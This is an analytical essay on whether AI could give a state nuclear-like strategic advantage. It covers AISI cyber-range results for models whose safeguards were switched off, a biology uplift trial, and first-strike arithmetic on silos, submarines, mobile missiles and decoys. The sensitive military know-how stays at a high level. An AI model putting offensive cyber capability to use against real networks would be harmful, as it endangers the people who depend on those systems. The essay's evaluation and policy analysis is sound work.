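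OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

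The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network also had no cloud services or real users. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although without login details.

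AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable for networks like Zero Energy, where a larger budget or a human helper might improve the models' performance, but it does not follow for a network with alert defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

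A state that wanted to disable another state's defences would have a much bigger task. An air-defence system or a power grid consists of many networks that different people built and maintain. If an attacker needed to bring down 20 of them and had an independent 90 per cent chance of success with each, the chance of bringing down all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish even a 90 per cent success rate, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve.

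An air force can manage if a few of the 20 radars survive, but a government that hoped to disarm a nuclear state would need near-perfect success, because the few weapons it missed could destroy its own cities.

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attack disrupted Ukrainian communications, but the army kept fighting. To have the effect in the table, AI would have to make such attacks much broader and longer-lasting, and nobody has publicly tested whether it can.

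### Destruction on a vast scale

No cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of a nuclear weapon. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replies that analysts should assess demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. The AISI ranges demonstrate a capability, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to use it or how many people would die if hospitals and power stations lost their computers for a month.

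Biological weapons are a more plausible route to deaths in the millions. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the practical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks relevant to producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

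In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate benefit or a small harm.

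Those models are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial has used the models of 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, although the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and well-resourced attackers are a different group from the novices in the trial.

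If AI let untrained people make dangerous pathogens, it would help small groups much more than it helped major powers, because governments can already hire biologists. No state would gain special protection from it.

A weapon that can kill huge numbers of people is not automatically a deterrent. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but because it kept the programme secret, it could hardly use the weapons to threaten anybody. A pathogen also spreads slowly and may infect the country that released it, which makes a threat to use it less believable. AI would have to remove some of these drawbacks before biological weapons could deter as nuclear weapons do.

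### Making invasion too costly

AI might make a country too dangerous to invade in two ways. It could give the country a way to retaliate, such as a cyberattack that would cripple the invader's economy. Or it could make the country's defence so effective that the invasion would fail, for example by directing large numbers of cheap drones. Pruet and colleagues point to Ukraine, where digital operations and unmanned systems have cast doubt on whether large weapons such as warships can survive.

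The AI would have to keep working after an invader's first strike. A ballistic-missile submarine is hard to find, but a data centre is a large building with a fixed address and an enormous electricity supply, so it would probably be among the invader's first targets. The model is easier to protect, because its owner can store copies of the weights in many places or with an ally. But the copies are useless without chips and electricity, so a state that wanted a "second strike" with AI would need hidden or scattered computers, or forces that could keep fighting without the large model.

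No public evaluation tests whether AI would deter an invasion. AISI's ranges measure whether a model can attack, but a state that is very good at attacking may still be very easy to invade. The best evidence would be a change in other governments' behaviour, such as a stronger neighbour giving up an invasion plan after it learned of the AI. Governments seldom publish such decisions, and a neighbour might have given up the plan for other reasons. War games could give weaker evidence sooner, if the players representing the invader knew what the AI could do and really wanted to win.

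### Speeding up the invention of weapons

AI could also matter by helping a country invent other weapons. Pruet and colleagues list fields where a discovery would have military consequences, including radar-absorbing coatings, batteries that keep drones in the air longer and new ways to break codes. They ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. If so, it could gain an advantage in many kinds of weapon at once, and its rivals would not know which to prepare for.

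The clearest results so far are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting.

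Results in other sciences are harder to judge. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. The two sides disagree about how much the AI contributed, not about whether the system exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

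Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check the answer. A new coating or battery has to work in the world, and someone must then manufacture it and train people to use it. Suppose a weapon takes 20 years to develop, of which 8 are research and 12 are testing, production and training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls to 12.8 years. That would be an important advantage, but development as a whole would be only about 1.6 times as fast. To do better, AI would have to speed up testing and production too.

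Code-breaking is an exception, because a mathematical discovery about an encryption method might be usable almost at once, without manufacturing anything. If AI does produce a sudden military advantage through science, code-breaking is one of the more likely areas for it.

Experts disagree widely about AI's overall effect on science. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI could slow science down if good predictions allowed researchers to keep using wrong theories for longer. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of this effect and no sound way of projecting it. The manuscripts and the enzyme are impressive examples, but we can't work out from them how much faster science as a whole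 is moving.

### Why a company's safety threshold is not a strategic one

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how dangerous a model must be before the company applies stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version, a model was Critical if it could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's later results on Zero Energy fit that description fairly well.

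The "Critical" designation measures what one model can do under test conditions, and OpenAI uses it to decide how to protect and release that model. It does not show that AI has reached the level of nuclear weapons in one field. OpenAI also wrote the definition and decided that Astra met it. A company has reasons to rate its product too high, which makes it look powerful, or too low, which lets the company sell it with fewer restrictions.

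Whether a model gives one state enough power over another to meet this threshold depends on both states. For example, whether Astra would let the United States disable Russian air defences depends on how well Russia has protected them, on Russia's own AI and on whether American forces could exploit the failure. It also depends on whether the US government has access to the unrestricted model. If Russia used an equally good model to repair its networks, both models might qualify for the Critical rating without giving either country any more freedom of action.

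Even a model well below a company's highest level could upset the balance of power between two poorly defended neighbours if only one of them had it.

The two kinds of threshold also require different standards of evidence. A developer should apply safeguards even if it only suspects that a model is dangerous, because unnecessary safeguards do relatively little harm. But a government that wrongly announces that its rival has gained a decisive weapon may provoke an arms race or an attack. The evidence that justifies a Critical rating is therefore not strong enough to justify a claim about the balance of power.

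### Gradual, abrupt or narrow progress

How AI improves also affects whether there will be a strategic threshold. Pruet and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, capabilities rise gradually as developers use more resources, in line with the view of AI as a normal technology. In the second, they rise abruptly, so a small lead might produce a decisive advantage. In the third, which they call "spiky AI", a system is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

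Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one leading in AI and one permanently behind. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the weaker country can tolerate the leader's advantage, and it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. There may then be no single moment when the leader becomes as safe as a nuclear power. If the benefits come abruptly, there is such a moment, and the weaker country has a reason to act before its rival reaches it.

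Spiky progress means that a country may reach several thresholds at different times. A government might become able to break into most networks years before it could invent a new weapon or resist an invasion. Its rivals could respond in that one field, for instance by disconnecting important systems from the internet. But they might also conclude, with some reason, that the government was close to the other thresholds. Models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, and Pruet and colleagues infer from this that the first developer to reach one threshold would be the first to reach many.

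In the Zero Energy results, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, but this jump may reflect smooth progress measured by a pass-or-fail test. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with a probability of 0.9, it completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. If the probability per step rises to 0.99, it succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. Such a jump is still real, because actual military operations are also chains of steps, but evaluators could see it coming if they measured each step.

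The evidence from late 2026 seems to fit the spiky case best. AI has improved rapidly in cyber and mathematics, but its progress in biology and weapons is much less certain. Some of this difference may only reflect which fields are easiest to measure. AISI can run another attack on a simulated network for a few hundred dollars, while a trial in a biology laboratory takes months and a weapons programme takes many years. AI might be more or less capable in biology and weapons than anyone has yet been able to show.

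### Which differences from the bomb matter

Two things can have the same strategic effect without being physically alike, as the Alps and the English Channel have both made invasion harder. Critics of the nuclear analogy usually list physical and commercial differences. Hatz collects several such objections, including that AI is digital, that private organisations develop it and that experts disagree about its risks. A difference matters here only if it changes p, C, the attacker's gain, or what the attacker knows about any of these.

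By this standard, AI's lack of an equivalent to fissile material matters less than critics suggest. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that governments can track nuclear materials much more easily than the components of AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a treaty with inspections, but it doesn't make AI less dangerous to an invader. If anything, a capability that nobody can count is harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

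Civilian use doesn't weaken AI's military effects, but it changes who has access to them. A company that sells its model worldwide may be selling it to a country its own government wants to deter. The safeguards on the public version then matter a great deal, and AISI's results show what the same models can do without those safeguards.

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison with AI useful in one respect, because the heads of a few companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people. But she points out that the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a model that one of these companies had released.

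Gibbons is mainly concerned with the concentration of responsibility, but her observation also matters for deterrence, because AI capabilities could work like a nuclear arsenal only if somebody still controls them. A threat works only if the person making it can hold back when the other side complies, as a president can by deciding not to launch. Once a chief executive has released a model's weights, they cannot decide how people use it, so neither the company nor its government can bargain with that capability.

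Copying is a bigger problem for the analogy, because it affects how long a leader stays ahead. AISI found that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models that the main American companies had released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI expects that open-weight models might match the Astra models' abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If so, any advantage from this level of ability will be brief, although the leader may have something better by then.

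Patching weakens the analogy with nuclear weapons most for cyberattacks. A nuclear test shows everyone that the bomb works without weakening the next one, whereas a government that demonstrates a cyberattack shows its opponent what to repair. The government can therefore keep the attack secret and ready for use, or reveal it to make a threat believable, but it has difficulty doing both.

AI might ease this dilemma if it found new weaknesses faster than defenders could repair the old ones. The number of weaknesses an attacker can use at any time is roughly the number it finds each month multiplied by the number of months each one lasts. An attacker who finds 20 a month has about 60 if defenders take three months to repair each one, but fewer than one on average if they take a day. The NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which Infosecurity Magazine reports, therefore matters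 for the balance of power as well as for office security.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so a cyber capability could resemble a nuclear arsenal only as long as its owner kept finding new weaknesses to exploit. But some military equipment stays in service for decades and is hard to update, so attackers might keep an advantage against it for a long time.

### Could anyone see the threshold?

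A capability can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. In 1949 the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles collected by paper filters on British and American weather aircraft. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. The Modern War Institute essay uses this episode to argue that rivals would find it much harder to recognise the arrival of superintelligence. No filter could detect a new ability in a data centre, and experts might take a long time to agree on what it was.

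AISI's experience with Zero Energy supports the essay. Its staff had designed the test and tried many earlier models, yet they were wrong about whether any 2026 model would solve it. A foreign intelligence service without access to the model would have much less evidence to judge by.

Secret discoveries make the problem worse. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication on the internet, years before academics published it, and kept it secret. A government could likewise keep secret a discovery that AI made inside a small data centre.

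Probably nobody could work out the threshold in advance, either. Before the first nuclear test, Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and found that it could not. Homeland Security Newswire recommends the same discipline for claims about AI. The attitude is right, but Bethe could compare how fast the reaction would release energy with how fast the air would lose it. Nobody has such equations for what the next AI model will be able to do to an opponent's defences.

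A dramatic test is not strictly necessary, however. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons or openly tested one, yet other governments have taken its arsenal into account for decades. They could infer that it existed from a reactor, intelligence and what physicists knew about bombs. Governments might learn to judge a country's AI in a similar way, from the number of chips it has, published evaluations and the performance of its commercial models. These signs are much less reliable than the evidence about Israel, because two models that used similar amounts of computing power can have very different abilities.

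A state that reaches the threshold without anyone noticing might gain little protection, since a rival that doesn't know about the capability has no reason to hold back. The state could demonstrate what it can do, but that would help others defend against it. A government could equally believe, wrongly, that a rival has reached the threshold, and may then give way or attack before things get worse. The United States faced this kind of doubt about North Korea's plutonium in 1994, and with AI, governments could face it about several rivals at once.

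## Could AI weaken the nuclear deterrents that states already have?

AI could change which governments can act freely even if it never deters anyone itself. If one state used AI to block another's nuclear retaliation, the second state would keep its warheads, but they would no longer protect it from conquest. This is the most direct way for AI to change states' freedom of action, because the attacker would already have the weapons for a first strike and would only have to find its targets and stop any surviving weapons from hitting back.

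Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make such a strike possible, and that the strike might start and end a war between great powers within hours. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical. Discussing their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they argued that even a state far ahead in AI would have to treat nuclear rivals carefully as long as those rivals could retaliate.

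Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three ways to prevent nuclear retaliation. A state could destroy all of its rival's weapons before the rival launches them, disable the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. The methods can also work together. A missile defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that a first strike had missed.

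### Missiles in silos

Missiles in silos have become much easier to destroy, and AI contributed little to this change. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) doubt that nuclear stalemates will last, in large part because missiles have become more accurate.

*The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* calculates that in 1985 the most powerful warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo. Two such warheads had about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.46²), so using two against each of 200 silos would have left 42 intact. In the article's model, a comparable attack in 2018 could have destroyed all 200.

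Better accuracy also reduced fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. Warheads aimed at the same silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, but all within six to eight seconds of the first explosion, before a dust cloud formed that would wreck later arrivals. This left time for only two warheads. A third was needed only if the first two failed, and a warhead that broke down on the way raised no dust at the target. The cloud therefore mattered mainly after a near miss, which was rare with accurate missiles.

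The result that no silos survive depends on several improvements at once. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that two modern warheads have about a 96 per cent chance of destroying one silo, which would still leave about eight out of 200. To destroy the rest, the attacker would need better fuses, more warheads or quick replacements for missiles that failed. Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model leaves out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches before the warheads arrive. Even so, the trend is convincing, because a silo can't move. States that want to be sure of retaliating increasingly need mobile weapons, and AI could make a much bigger difference to finding those than to destroying silos.

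### Finding submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks most radio waves, including radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the surrounding sea. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

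AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull or a trace of a wake on a satellite's radar image may mean nothing alone. Software that compared thousands of such readings might find a pattern that no analyst would notice, and underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

But software cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor. A hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive has only about 2.2 times the range. Covering 50 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 16 million detectors with a range of one kilometre, or about 3.4 million of the more sensitive ones. Navies would need far fewer sensors if they watched ports and straits and followed submarines from there, but they could lose a submarine once it reached open water.

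Pruet and colleagues take the possibility of a breakthrough seriously. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can detect extremely small magnetic changes, but they must be kept very cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. Researchers are beginning to use AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

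Pruet and colleagues also imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s. Before the last of them was first deployed, sensing would already be about fifty years ahead of what the submarines' designers expected by the time they retired.

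The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and it describes the state of science. A navy would still have to build the sensors and place them, some in waters its rival controls. Faster science might also help to hide submarines. But the problem in the example is real, because a navy that learns its submarines have become visible cannot replace them for many years.

It could respond sooner in other ways, and Winter-Levy mentions jamming, false sensor data and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home and protect them with their own sensors. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic-missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least the next 20 years. A forecast that long has to assume that countermeasures will keep pace, and the OpenAI example puts that assumption in doubt.

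At times during the Cold War, according to Press, the United States was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea, often without the Soviet Union knowing. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union still had missiles in silos, so the United States could not have disarmed it by sinking the submarines.

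### How many submarines have to survive?

Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 4 per cent. Britain relies entirely on submarines and may have only one on patrol, which would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

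Assuming independence is reasonable if the attacker has to hunt each submarine separately, but not if a new sensor exposes them all together. Suppose the sensor has a 90 per cent chance of working, and finds every submarine if it works and none if it doesn't. Each submarine still faces a 90 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance that any survive is now 10 per cent instead of 34 per cent, and building more submarines of the same kind would not raise that chance.

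The attacker's failures may also have a common cause. Software that finds 99 per cent of submarines in exercises could fail against all of them in a war, because the enemy has changed its routines or saved its best decoys. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this, the chance that some submarines survive is at least 5 per cent, however well the software works otherwise.

Even a 4 per cent chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. Deterrence would fail only if the attacker hoped to gain more than a twenty-fifth of what it would lose from retaliation. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and it is hard to think of a political aim worth a one-in-25 chance of being hit by them. The attacker would also have to trust the estimate. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with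 complete certainty.

Scholars disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Press describes optimists, who think even a small chance of retaliation will deter almost anyone, and pessimists, who want deterrence to work even against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists when designing their own forces. China was the exception for years but has since begun building an arsenal that could survive an attack.

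The pessimists are right that crises are different, because a leader who expects an attack cannot count on peace by holding back. If they think the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of striking first, a first strike that carries a 4 per cent risk of retaliation may look safer. The same small chance of retaliation could therefore deter an attack in a quiet year but not in a crisis.

### Tracking mobile missiles

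Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which crews can hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, as Lieber and Press recall in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

They also calculated that, with newer equipment, American radar satellites could photograph the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and American drones could watch the country's entire road network continuously. The drones matter most, because in 90 minutes a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 60 kilometres or disappear into a tunnel. Russia and China are much larger and have far better air defences, so continuous drone surveillance would be harder there.

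All this equipment produces more images than people can examine, and AI can search them for trucks and learn how missile units behave. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, has given armed forces a new ability to track moving targets. He compares this to the way American car insurers use phone apps to record where customers drive and how they brake. From these habits, an insurer can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

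The comparison is helpful, but drivers install the app to get a discount, while a missile crew would try to avoid being tracked. The crew can leave its phones behind and change its routes, though it can't avoid all routine because it needs fuel, maintenance and sleep. Even so, the attacker would have to find every missile truck and follow it until a warhead arrived, which could take half an hour for a missile fired from another continent.

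Physicists who wrote to the American Physical Society objected that Lieber and Press had not compared the progress of states searching for nuclear weapons with that of states hiding them. This is a serious gap, because the states hiding weapons can jam sensors and attack satellites. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving together. Bracken agrees that no technological advantage lasts very long, although a first strike would need only a short one.

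### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to stop the launch order instead of destroying the weapons. AI would probably help most with cyberattacks, which the models of 2026 already carry out very well in tests. It could also help with deception. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility of deepfakes, convincing fake audio or video, that imitate people in a country's nuclear chain of command.

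American nuclear command and communications rely on more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, according to the same essay. An attacker would have to simultaneously block every route an order could take, and keep them all blocked while it destroyed the weapons. It would also have few chances to practise on the real networks without revealing itself.

Governments can prepare for this by arranging retaliation that needs no new order. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such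 arrangements make an attack on communications much less useful, but some also make accidental war more likely.

The danger can arise without any plan for a first strike. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that the American way of fighting a conventional war makes attacks on an enemy's nuclear command system more likely, even if Washington is trying to avoid escalation. Because some radars and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a government whose network began to fail would not know whether its enemy was trying to win a conventional battle or disable its nuclear forces.

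### Missile defence

Missile defences could stop some of the weapons that survived a first strike. Press reports that new semiconductors have made American naval radars 35 times as sensitive, so a few ships could defend an area the size of the United States. If radars detect a missile earlier, the defenders have time to fire at it, check whether they hit it, and fire again if they missed.

AI might help with the hardest part of missile defence, telling warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light balloon decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Press thinks AI may let radars tell the two apart by small differences in how objects of different mass move, but he does not expect an impenetrable defence.

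The more warheads a state can fire after a first strike, the harder it is for a defence to stop them all. Suppose a defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. If five warheads survive the first strike, the chance of stopping all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, ten will get through on average, and the defence has practically no chance of stopping every one.

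Missile defence threatens small arsenals much more than large ones. States usually respond by building more warheads and decoys, or weapons that avoid the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that missile interceptors could not reach.

### Why decoys may gain as much as sensors

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states deceive their enemies as much as observe them. The Modern War Institute essay applies this idea to submarines: many underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, changing their sound and movements as conditions changed.

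Suppose four submarines hide among 36 such decoys, and the attacker can't tell them apart and has enough weapons for only 20 of the 40 targets. The chance that those 20 include all four submarines is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 5 per cent. The attacker would probably fail to destroy all the submarines even though it had located every one.

The attacker needs AI to provide near-certainty about every target, while the defender needs it only to create doubt about a few. A navy can record its own submarines as often as it likes and use the recordings to make its decoys more realistic. An enemy has fewer examples of those submarines to train its software on, and usually cannot check in peacetime whether the software was right.

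Still, decoys have limits. An enemy that follows a submarine from the moment it leaves port will not lose it just because a drone makes the same noise somewhere else. A small drone also cannot easily imitate a submarine's sound, magnetic field and wake at once, so combining sensors would help the attacker. Press expects AI to become harder to fool as it trains on more data. Even sceptics, he adds, accept that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that their weapons can survive.

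Geist considers the consequences of a world full of deception far from obvious, and he does not claim that it would be safe. If nobody could be sure where the weapons were, a first strike would be riskier. But governments would also be less sure of their own warning systems, and might spend heavily on more weapons and more aggressive spying to compensate.

### Fear of being vulnerable

A government reacts to what it believes about its forces, and those beliefs may be wrong. Soviet leaders who did not know that the Americans were following their submarines had no reason to panic. With AI, a government seems at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and overestimate a rival's abilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries will accept when they bring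 AI into nuclear forces.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race for superintelligence could end in defeat, war or loss of control over the AI. They discuss the fear that AI will find submarines and mobile missiles or make a perfect missile defence possible, but cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

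The simplest response to fears that a deterrent is vulnerable is a larger arsenal. In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel criticises Lieber and Press for encouraging the worst fears of Russian and Chinese planners. He recalls that in 1961 the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that American satellites had shown how far behind it was in intercontinental missiles. In his account, this drove Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba secretly. Khrushchev had other motives, including the defence of Cuba, but the episode shows that a government may take great risks when it learns that its deterrent is weak. Von Hippel also suspects that American missile defence is one reason China has been building more missiles that can reach the United States.

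A government can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. This protects missiles in silos without any new equipment, but it leaves very little time to discover a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. In 1995 Russia's system misidentified a scientific rocket launched off Norway as a missile from an American submarine, and such a missile could have reached Moscow in about ten minutes. A leader who thought a disarming strike was impossible would have good reason to dismiss such an alarm, but doing so would be much harder if the leader believed that AI had exposed the rest of the arsenal.

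Delegating launch decisions to military commanders or a machine is riskier still. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet system as a precedent. Several governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way of holding each other to it.

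Press believes states can deter attack more safely than by launching on warning or greatly expanding their arsenals. He recommends a mixture of silos, submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles, so that an attacker would have to solve several different problems at once. Rich countries can build such a force, but Lieber and Press expect weaker nuclear states to find it increasingly hard to protect their arsenals against a technologically advanced enemy. AI is therefore much more likely to weaken North Korea's deterrent than Russia's.

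Even against a weaker state, the country leading in AI would not automatically gain freedom of action. If North Korea thought the United States could disarm it, it might give way in a dispute. It might instead put its missiles on constant alert and let local commanders launch them. American leaders would then have to be more careful in every crisis than before, even if their AI could find nearly all of the missiles.

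## Would an AI lead turn into lasting national power?

A country that led in AI could gain power over its rivals by becoming much richer and better armed, even if their nuclear forces stayed safe. Some researchers expect a lead to widen because better AI would speed up AI research and, later, the development of weapons and industry. A few months' head start could then decide which governments can act freely for a long time. Others think that inventing a technology first matters much less than getting a whole economy to use it, so a country could trail in AI research for years and still end up stronger.

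### How a small lead might grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a slightly milder one, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Either would give a government far more power than nuclear weapons do, since nuclear states often fail to get what they demand.

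Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems that can do AI research to make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He then expects the resulting systems to speed up robotics, manufacturing and weapons research. He compares the military result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with far better technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army. The comparison fairly illustrates what a technological lead can do in a conventional war, but China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not.

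In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They add that rivals might expect any such advantage to be temporary.

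### What is a six-month lead worth?

If AI capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If it doubles every month, the same lag gives a factor of 2^6, or 64.

The leader does not pull away in either case, because the ratio between leader and follower stays the same as long as the doubling time and the lag do. That ratio grows only if the leader's progress speeds up before the follower's does, or if the follower falls more months behind. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on progress accelerating, not just on it being fast.

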